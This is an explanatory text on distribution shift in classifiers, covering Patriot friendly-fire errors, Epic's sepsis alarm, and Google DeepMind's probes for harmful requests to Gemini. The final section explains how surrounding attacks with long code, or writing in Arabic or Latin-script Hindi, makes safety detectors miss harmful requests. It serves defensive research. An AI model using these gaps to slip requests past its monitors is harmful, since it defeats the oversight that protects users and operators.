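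A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, by crews trained to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq in 2003. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft there. In 30 days, its crews engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The task force put the ratio of friends to enemies at 4,000 to 1, though these figures give about 4,556 to 1. Boese's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that crews let six more Iraqi missiles pass because of where they were likely to land. Counting those lowers the ratio to about 2,733 to 1.

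Of the 11 US engagements, nine were against missiles and two (18%) hit friendly aircraft, a positive predictive value of 82%. But the two losses came from 41,000 sorties, a rate of only one in 20,500. The table keeps that rate and the number of missiles fixed and varies the number of friendly flights.

| Friendly sorties | Expected friendly losses | Engagements that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.0004 | 99.995% |
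| 900 | 0.04 | 99.5% |
| 4,100 | 0.2 | 98% |
| 41,000 | 2 | 82% |

Friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles over Iraq, so an error rate that would hardly matter if the numbers were equal produced nearly one wrong shot in five. The rate is rough because it is based on only two losses, and it could easily have been several times higher or lower by chance. It is also rough because many flights never came near a battery, while others passed several. The task force estimated that about 60 Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even very rare failures could kill someone.

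The table also omits alarms that did not lead to a launch. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, most of which led to no shot. If there were 200, and all 15 Iraqi missiles also appeared on the screens, only about 7% of the missile tracks were real. The record was worse for anti-radiation missiles. All nine successful engagements were of ballistic missiles, and the only shot at a supposed anti-radiation missile destroyed the Tornado.

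Prevalence shift may not explain the whole problem, because the unfamiliar false tracks suggest that the error rate per flight was higher in Iraq than in the conditions the designers expected.

### Failures that had little to do with the setting

The British board named eight contributing factors, and several could have caused an accident in any war. The most direct was the Tornado's transponder, which had probably lost power without the cockpit instruments showing it. The board found no firm evidence that the transponder responded to any query during the mission. An encrypted reply would have stopped the battery from firing. The battery could also have used a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft shared, but it had not loaded the codes.

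These failures push errors in one direction, because a broken transponder makes a friendly aircraft look hostile but cannot make an enemy missile look friendly. The Defense Science Board task force found that the encrypted mode had performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

The battery that shot down the Tornado was also short of information. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew contacted headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise the jet as friendly. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, but had little practice in spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.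 According to the Ministry of Defence summary, they had about a minute to decide, but Hawley (2007) puts it at less than ten seconds in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*.

US Central Command put more weight on the transponder. Its investigators found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) argues against treating such an accident as a chain of broken parts, because dangerous interactions can arise even when every part works. The Tornado's descent is an example, since the pilot followed the published procedure for returning to base and the computer applied its criteria as written.

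Hawley found that Patriot tests before the war had already revealed the misclassification problem, but the Army had neither fully corrected the software nor warned operators about it in training.

A more recent case suggests that friendly fire can happen even when real attacks are common. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that the jet's track had been wrongly labelled an anti-ship cruise missile, and that Houthi forces had fired dozens of missiles at the Navy in the preceding months. The ship also fired at a second jet and narrowly missed. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes both incidents to several factors, including the stress of the Red Sea campaign.

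### Restrictions on automatic firing

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby, apparently so that commanders could take a second look before a launch. This safeguard was in place when the F/A-18 was shot down. According to Hawley, an officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. According to Central Command's summary, however, the command centre ordered the launch.

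A delay did prevent a shootdown elsewhere that night. Riggs's Army sources told him that a battery about 100 miles further south had orders to fire at the other F/A-18 in White's pair. Its officers had more time, so they examined the flight data first and held their fire. The next day the crew of the battery that had shot down White saw 15 supposed missiles at once. They had authority to shoot but no longer trusted the system, and did nothing.

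The Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own approval for every shot. It still held this power in 2017. Hawley considers that the rule effectively took Patriot out of combat, because a ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain approval. Patriot crews launched nothing more during the invasion, which removed the false alarms. No more ballistic missiles came either, so nobody learned how many the rule would have let through.

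The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to approve each engagement but does not put the launchers on standby. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011) describes it as a step back from fully automated firing. The Defense Science Board had also recommended more operator control, repairs to IFF, and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

More human control helps only if people can exercise it. Hawley argues that people are poor at watching an automated system for hours and then intervening within seconds, and that a badly trained crew leaves the machine in control regardless of the rules. He also accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who had to approve each shot.

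When the Army tested new software and a larger command team in 2006, Hawley reports, simulated friendly-fire incidents like those in Iraq were still all too frequent. In 2017 the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, was still asking for exercises with large numbers of different aircraft and a flight test against an anti-radiation missile target. The Army had postponed one such flight test to 2021 because no target was available.

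### Proposals to limit autonomous weapons by setting

In automatic mode, Patriot can select and attack a target without further human action, which is the usual definition of an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly, and restricts the rest. In 2021 it recommended limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use, and suggested using these weapons only where no civilians are present. A 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) likewise treated control over a weapon's surroundings as part of human control.

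The Iraq figures support part of this case. An area limit that kept nine in ten friendly flights away from the batteries would have cut expected losses from 2 to 0.2 (third row of the table) without any improvement in the classifier, assuming the remaining flights were no more likely than the others to look like missiles. A time limit could confine automatic mode to heavy attacks, when conditions are closest to those its designers expected.

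The other limits would have helped less in 2003. A ban on use near civilians would not have protected two military jets. The British board wanted a tighter definition of an anti-radiation missile, which might have saved the Tornado. A rule that allowed fire only at ballistic missiles would not have saved the F/A-18, because Patriot had classified its track as a ballistic missile. Any limit on target type depends on a classification that may be wrong. Area limits are hard to apply when friendly aircraft need the defended airspace. The Tornado's base was in that airspace, and the procedure for returning aircraft did not account for the batteries' positions.

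Governments disagree about whether such limits should be law. On 21 November 2026, the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years developing an instrument on autonomous weapons but left open whether it would be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A month earlier, 163 states had backed a UN General Assembly committee's call for negotiations. About 100 wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports. The convention works by consensus, so any one state can block a proposal, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

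In earlier rounds of the talks, the United States and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons. The United States also argued that autonomous functions could make attacks more precise and spare civilians. That could be true of some weapons in some settings, and the loss of the two jets in 2003 does not disprove it. Patriot's record also does not show how well legal limits would work, because the strictest rule of 2003 was never tested in a missile attack, the task force's full report is classified, and Riggs found that none of the data recorders in the battalion that shot down the F/A-18 had been working.

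## The Epic sepsis alarm in different hospitals

Hospital software stores the scores it calculates, so researchers can count its missed cases and false alarms, which nobody could do reliably for Patriot. They have studied the Epic Sepsis Model especially closely. This alarm comes with the electronic patient records software that Epic Systems sells to hospitals. The software serves 54% of patients in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

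Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's uncontrolled response to an infection. On average, 24.4% of patients die within 30 days, according to a meta-analysis cited in *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the early symptoms are vague and doctors don't agree on a single definition of sepsis. An alarm that went off hours before anyone suspected sepsis would be valuable.

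Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts from a patient's record, such as age, test results and medication, and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, which Epic advised hospitals to set between 5 and 8. Epic built the model from 405,000 patient encounters that took place at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021).

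### Labels and inputs that came from doctors' decisions

Epic used hospital bills to label past patients in its training data as septic or not. It dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests, as the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains. Billing practices differ between hospitals and between departments. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised would usually have no bill for it, and so would be labelled as not septic.

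The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 3 pm and orders an antibiotic, and the records date the patient's sepsis from 5 pm. The order raises the score, and the alarm goes off at 3:15. In a test on old records, this looks like a correct warning almost two hours early, although the doctor had already suspected the infection. If nobody suspects another patient's sepsis, no order raises that patient's score, and the alarm may never go off. If the hospital also never bills for that patient's sepsis, the missing alarm looks correct in the test.

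Antibiotic orders are therefore a shortcut, like the chest drains in X-rays of pneumothorax. They accompany sepsis in old records but are absent when an early warning would be most useful, so the model probably tends to miss septic patients whom doctors have not yet suspected. Researchers call this problem label leakage because information about the label leaks into the inputs.

### The Michigan tests

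Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. They defined sepsis mainly by clinical criteria and counted only scores from before its onset. The AUROC was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the alarm went off in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of alarms were correct. The alarm identified 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, about one for every 38 alarms.

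The hospital, the definition of sepsis and its timing all differed from those in Epic's tests, so the new hospital may not explain the whole drop. A later study elsewhere defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and found an AUROC of 0.83, as Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) note in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. This suggests the changed definition, a form of concept shift, mattered a good deal. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

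Epic told Tech Brew (2021) that the Michigan test lacked the validation and tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic also argued a higher threshold would suit physicians and nurses better. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more than 67% of cases, and it could not have improved the AUROC.

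A second Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), measured how much the model depended on doctors' decisions. It used 77,582 hospital stays, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The team looked for the first sign that a doctor might suspect sepsis: an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which builds up in the blood of very sick patients. In 85% of sepsis cases, this sign came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. The team then calculated the model's performance three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

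| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the bottom row, the share of alarms that were correct is about the same as the share of all patients who developed sepsis, so an alarm at that stage gave doctors no useful information.

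Leakage was only part of the reason the AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15 between the second and third tests. The record contains less information early in a stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell between those tests, from 0.60 to 0.51, so perhaps 0.09 of the Epic model's loss would have occurred without leakage.

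### Hospitals with sicker patients

A study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, described in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the first version of the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. The researchers suggested that such models may be most useful at hospitals where patients are less sick.

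Their explanation was that sepsis is hard to distinguish from other problems in very sick patients. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* supports this with data from one institution. In the emergency department, 95.1% of clinical measurements differed significantly between septic and other patients, compared with only 37.7% in intensive care. Differences in patient numbers could account for some of that gap, but in some departments common signs of infection, such as white blood cell count, did not separate the two groups.

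The alarm can perform poorly even where patients are less acutely ill. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston, where about 4% of patients had sepsis. The alarm caught 14.7% of the cases that developed within six hours, and 7.6% of its alarms were correct by that measure. Over the whole hospital stay, 31% of alarms were for patients with sepsis, but half of those came after the sepsis had begun.

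Houston and Michigan both used a threshold of 6, but the alarm went off for 5% of patients in Houston and 18% in Michigan. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because many emergency patients go home within hours and the Houston alarm appeared only when someone opened the patient's record. Still, hospitals that copy a threshold cannot expect the same number of alarms.

A 2026 meta-analysis pooled 22 studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 34 sites and 2.3 million patients. The sepsis model had a mean AUROC of 0.65, below the range of uncertainty around Epic's own figure, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models, and that its current sepsis model can be adapted to each hospital. This reasonably defends the newer model, but more than 100 healthcare organisations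 were still using the old one in August 2025.

### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic started work on a new version in February 2021, before the first Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. Epic adopted an international definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The computerised form of that definition counts patients as septic if their organ function worsens by a set amount and doctors order a culture and antibiotics. Epic also made the model less reliant on antibiotic orders and recommended training it on each hospital's own data before use, according to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. The new version combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

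*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters, 7,401 of them with sepsis, at four US health systems. All four had tuned the model on their own past patients. For each site, the researchers found the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | Alarms that were right |
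|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Version 1 ran silently on the same patients and did worse at every site. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alarms were correct.

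Leakage was also a much smaller problem. When the team counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture, the AUROC of version 2 fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in New England, and found no drop in AUROC under the Sepsis-3 definition when they excluded scores recorded after the first culture or antibiotic order. Excluding scores recorded after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. But the share of alarms that were correct improved across the range of thresholds, so this exclusion may also have changed which patients were in the comparison.

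False alarms remained common. A hospital that responded to every alert would handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Wong and colleagues (2026) recommend silencing repeat alerts for a patient for some hours, which reduces the workload but does not make the alerts more accurate. However, early false alarms can then suppress later alerts that would have been right. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) simulated eight hours of silence at three hospitals near Boston, and the AUROC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53.

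The 60% sensitivity in the table leaves out some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they count as missed, the alarm caught about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Ignoring the early scores is a simple form of abstention, and how many sepsis cases it misses depends on how quickly a hospital can run a blood test. These patients are already very sick when they arrive, so doctors may recognise many of the cases without an alarm.

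None of these figures include patients with sepsis who never received antibiotics, because the Sepsis-3 criteria require an antibiotic order. An alarm could help these patients most, but a study that relies on these labels counts them as free of sepsis. If the alarm goes off for one of them and no doctor acts on it, the study records a false alarm.

### One threshold for every hospital

If all four health systems had used Michigan's threshold of 14, the other three would have caught more than 60% of their cases, but with more false alarms than the table shows. If all four had used Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan, Oregon and MetroHealth would each have missed more than 40% of their cases, with Michigan missing the largest share. According to Tuttle and colleagues, Epic recommended starting with 25. That threshold would have caused extra misses at Michigan and extra false alarms at the other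 three. A hospital can therefore predict whether a borrowed threshold will cause more misses or more false alarms only after testing the model on its own patients.

Differences between patients may not be the only reason for the spread. Each health system had tuned the model separately, so a score of 20 at Michigan came from a different model than a score of 20 at Emory. Dutta and colleagues point out that the scores were also not probabilities, so a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk of sepsis. A locally tuned model therefore still needs a local threshold, and the tuning may even increase that need.

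A single threshold can also produce different error rates for different groups of patients within a hospital. At a threshold of 25, the model that Tuttle and colleagues tested missed 65% of septic patients under 34 and wrongly flagged under 1% of patients that age without sepsis. Among patients over 69, the corresponding rates were 33% and 32%. The 65% is a rough estimate because only 54 of the younger patients had sepsis, but the difference in false alarms is based on thousands of patients. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced misses and false alarms was 9 for all patients and 18 for those admitted through the emergency department.

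The alarm's measured accuracy also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions to the same 198,494 encounters. At a threshold of 9, the alarm would have gone off for 21.2% of patients. Under Sepsis-3, 2.9% of patients had sepsis and 11.4% of those alarms were right. Under the definition that US hospitals use for quality reporting, only 1.2% of patients had sepsis, so at most about 6% of the same alarms could have been right. The AUROC was nevertheless higher under the reporting definition, at 0.94 compared with 0.89 under Sepsis-3. A hospital that chose its threshold under Sepsis-3 and judged the alarm by the reporting definition would count more false alarms than it expected, even though the patients and scores were the same.

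### Better design, local tuning or easier patients

Version 2 did better than version 1 in the four-site study, but it had both a new design and local tuning, so their effects can't be separated in that study. Tuttle and colleagues studied Boston hospitals that used version 2 without local tuning. Its AUROC there was 0.86, in the middle of the range for the tuned copies. This suggests that much of the improvement came from the new design, but the evidence is weak because the patients and some of the methods were different. A direct test would run tuned and untuned copies on the same patients.

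The AUROC of 0.86 may also be too high. For patients who developed sepsis, the researchers used the highest score in the eight hours before it began. For everyone else, they used the highest score in the whole stay. Patients without sepsis usually went home sooner, so they had fewer chances to reach a high score. When the researchers judged each prediction by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and about 4% of alerts were correct. Nurses and doctors receive alerts one at a time, so this measure is closer to their experience of the alarm.

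The AUROC also depends on how many clearly healthy people are in the comparison. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of patients went home from the emergency department, and many of them were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 for all patients but 0.75 for those admitted through the emergency department.

Suppose a model ranks septic patients above patients without sepsis 95% of the time when the latter are sent home, but only 75% of the time when they are admitted. At a hospital where 70% of patients without sepsis go home, the AUROC is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.75, or 0.89. At a hospital where only 30% go home, it is 0.81 because the mix of patients is harder, even though the model is equally good at both hospitals.

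That could explain much of the difference between the four health systems in the table. The median visit lasted about five hours or less at Emory and MetroHealth, where the AUROC was highest, compared with about 22 hours at Michigan and 30 hours in Oregon.

The advice to use these alarms at hospitals with less sick patients involves a tradeoff. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC and the lowest rate of sepsis, yet a smaller share of its alarms were right than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. Per 1,000 patients, MetroHealth would have had about 39 false alarms and caught 11 cases, while Oregon would have had about 112 false alarms and caught 38. Limiting the alarm to hospitals like MetroHealth would reduce total false alarms, but it would also remove the alarm from hospitals with more cases to find.

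### Sepsis Watch and the effect on patients

Some sepsis models have kept their accuracy at new hospitals. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University's health system, on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in a community health system. Its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, and the researchers concluded that it could be used in different settings with little variation in performance.

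The many healthy patients in emergency departments probably helped Sepsis Watch achieve a high AUROC, but they don't guarantee one. Dutta and colleagues cite a study of another emergency department in which the first version of Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.77 and the second 0.90. Sepsis Watch is therefore evidence that a model can still rank patients well at a new hospital. But a high AUROC does not show that a threshold chosen at Duke would produce the same balance of misses and false alarms elsewhere.

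Even an alarm with many errors can help patients if staff respond well to it. At MetroHealth, emergency patients whose doctors could see Epic's early warning got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who received usual care. This was the version of the alarm that had done badly in Michigan, since the results appeared before Epic released version 2. But Kamran and colleagues cite a study at another hospital in which patients with sepsis got antibiotics no sooner after the hospital started using the model.

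Another hospital study found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44% lower after staff began receiving alerts from Epic's model than before. Dutta and colleagues warn that this result could be misleading, because the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and a campaign against sepsis can lead staff to diagnose milder cases they would previously have missed. Suppose a hospital records 1,000 sepsis patients in a year and 100 die. The next year, it records the same number of similar patients and deaths, plus 500 milder cases with 5 deaths. The death rate falls from 10% to 7%, although treatment has not improved.

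A before-and-after comparison can show how much deaths fell after a hospital introduced the alarm, but not whether the alarm was the cause, because staffing, treatment, the patients and the recording of sepsis may have changed at the same time. Hospitals can improve the design by introducing the alarm on a few wards at a time and comparing them with wards that don't have it yet. This helps rule out changes that affect the whole hospital, but not differences in how each ward prepares for the alarm. MetroHealth's study gives stronger evidence because the hospital randomly assigned patients to the alarm group or the comparison group during the same period, though it covered only one emergency department.

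## Detectors of harmful requests to Gemini

Companies that run large language models, the programs behind chatbots, use classifiers to catch dangerous requests, such as a request for help with a cyberattack. The inputs to these classifiers vary more than those of a sepsis alarm at any one hospital, ranging from a single typed line to a whole library of program code. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured how this difference in length affects the classifiers' errors. Their findings shaped the detectors that Google now runs on Gemini, its main language model.

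The researchers chose cyberattacks partly because dangerous requests about them closely resemble legitimate ones. A security student may ask how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, and a programmer may ask for help checking their own code for weaknesses. A detector has to allow both requests and still flag one for instructions on breaking into a database.

### How an activation probe works

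A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, that carry information about the token and the text before it. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The model already computes them to produce an answer, so the probe adds very little computation. The team estimates that running the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model to judge the request.

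The probe gives each token a score, which is high if the token looks like part of an attack request. It then combines the token scores into one score for the whole prompt, however long it is. An averaging probe takes the mean. An attention probe takes a weighted mean, and learns in training which tokens should count for more. A maximum probe keeps only the highest score. The maximum probes in the study had 10 or 20 separate sets of token scores and added up the highest score from each set.

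### Short prompts in training, long prompts in the test

The training set had 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attack requests, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 longer conversations that turned into attacks. The team also used short prompts to set the thresholds, giving the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the miss rate because almost all real traffic is harmless.

For the long test prompts, the team surrounded short requests with program code from public repositories. The harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. Adding code around a request does not change whether it is an attack, so this is covariate shift.

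| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short harmless prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Maximum probe, 10 sets | 15.31% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 7.76% |
| Maximum probe, 20 sets | 9.51% | 0.0% | 1.12% | 82.14% |
| Rolling-window probe | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
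| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.40% | 1.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

In Kramár and colleagues' results, the averaging and attention probes missed most of the long attacks, while the larger maximum probe caught every one but also flagged four in five harmless long prompts. The attention probe therefore raised too few alarms on long prompts, although the paper describes it as raising too many.

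### Why length pushes the errors in opposite directions

Suppose an attack request has 50 tokens that score +10 each, every other token scores −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average score is (500 − 50) ÷ 100, or 4.5, and the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the same request gives an average of (500 − 899,950) ÷ 900,000, or about −1. The average falls below zero once the prompt is longer than 550 tokens.

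Lowering the threshold would not solve this. In this example, a long prompt without an attack scores exactly −1, and adding the attack raises the score by only 0.0006. Ordinary differences between pieces of code would change the score by much more.

The attention probe has the same problem, but only on longer inputs. If it gives each attack token 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, the weighted average stays positive for inputs of up to about 500,000 tokens. At 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.42 and the probe misses the attack.

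With a maximum probe, extra text cannot hide a high score, but every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If each harmless token has a probability p of setting off the alarm, and the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 0.1% for 1,000 tokens and 59% for 900,000. At 900,000 tokens, a rate of only about two false alarms per million tokens would raise that chance to 82.14%. Real tokens are not independent, because suspicious-looking ones tend to occur together, so the true rate probably rises more slowly with length.

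Which error would increase on longer prompts could have been predicted from how a probe combined its scores, but the size of the increase was much harder to predict. Two maximum probes that differed mainly in their number of score sets flagged 7.76% and 82.14% of the harmless long prompts. Results for maximum probes also varied widely with the random starting point of training.

The team repeated the analysis with less weight on missed attacks, which led to stricter thresholds for flagging a prompt. The larger maximum probe then flagged 23.40% of harmless long prompts, but it missed 18.33% of short attacks, about twice as many as before. The averaging probe missed every long attack.

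### Remedies and their costs

The rolling-window probe takes a weighted average over each window of 10 neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average. In the example above, with equal weights, a window full of attack tokens scores 10 however long the prompt is. A stray harmless token that scores +10 shares its window with nine tokens at −1, so that window scores only 0.1. The team trained this probe only on short prompts, and it missed 3.03% of long attacks. A long prompt still has more windows that could cause a false alarm, and the false alarm rate was somewhat higher on long prompts than on short ones.

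Training on long prompts worked about as well. The attention probe's miss rate on long attacks dropped from 87.88% to 1.34%, so the design could handle them once it had suitable examples. But training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens did not fit in the memory of the team's processors.

The plain attention probe was among the best designs on a set of public classification tasks where the training and test examples came from the same source, so a test on such data would not have shown the need for either remedy.

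Another option is a cascade, in which the probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high and otherwise passes the request to a language model. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The most accurate setting passed on about 8% of requests. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the evidence that the cascade is more accurate is tentative.

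A cascade can correct the probe's mistakes only when the probe's score falls in the uncertain range. The averaging probe in the example gives a long attack almost the same score as harmless code, so the cascade would clear the attack without running the larger model. The larger model can also be worse at detecting long attacks. Flash-Lite, a cheaper version of Flash, missed 11.37% of short attacks and 55.41% of long ones. Flash did well on long prompts, but it wrongly flagged 14.09% of short, legitimate security questions, compared with 6.71% for the rolling-window probe.

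All these figures for long prompts come from artificial examples, in which a short request appears in one place and code from public repositories fills the rest. A real user's long prompt might spread a harmful purpose across many files, which a window of 10 tokens could miss.

### Unfamiliar wording and languages

Probes can also fail on prompts of ordinary length. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes trained to detect malicious requests. They were more than 98% accurate on data like their training examples, but on other datasets their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points, in some cases to nearly zero. Random guessing between two classes would be right about half the time, so an accuracy near zero means the probe had learned a cue that indicated the wrong class in the new data.

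Language is a more common source of shift. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) tested five open systems on hate speech in eleven languages. The harmful examples expressed hatred without slurs or swearing, and the harmless ones superficially resembled hate speech, for example by quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. The table shows results for four of the systems in three of the languages. Three of these systems are guard models, language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe. The Hindi examples are in Latin letters, which many people use online, but safety tests rarely include such text.

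| Hate missed / harmless text flagged | English | Arabic | Hindi in Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, small | 15.0% / 41.3% | 49.7% / 43.4% | 72.1% / 22.7% |
| Qwen3Guard, large | 8.6% / 26.2% | 63.4% / 28.7% | 77.1% / 19.9% |
| PolyGuard | 0.7% / 60.7% | 15.9% / 69.0% | 40.0% / 56.7% |
| Older toxicity classifier | 42.1% / 51.8% | 51.7% / 43.9% | 18.6% / 57.7% |

All three guard models missed far more hate in Arabic and Hindi than in English, while their false alarms changed much less or fell. The large Qwen3Guard missed less hate than the small one in English but more in Arabic and Hindi. Its AUROC in Hindi was 0.54, close to guessing, although native speakers classified the same examples with a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.92.

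The fifth system, a list of offensive words, had its Hindi entries in the native script, so it matched nothing in Latin letters, missed all the hate and raised no false alarms. But unfamiliar text does not always lead to more misses. The toxicity classifier missed less hate in Hindi than in English and raised slightly more false alarms, because its scores for Hindi tended to be higher. The guard models' error rates call for some caution, since their developers built them to judge requests to chatbots, not to detect hate speech.

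Other developers have seen the same tendency to miss harm. *SingGuard* (2026) reports that several guard models flag too few unsafe prompts in languages other than English. Their positive predictive value stays high because they flag few prompts, so they can look reliable even though their sensitivity drops sharply.

Adding translated examples can introduce the opposite bias. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on another guard model, warns that a language becomes a misleading cue if it is not equally common in safe and unsafe examples. If developers translated only the harmful prompts into Chinese, for instance, the model would tend to flag harmless Chinese sentences. HaloGuard's developers therefore translated both harmful and harmless examples into 46 languages.

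### Watching for shift in live traffic

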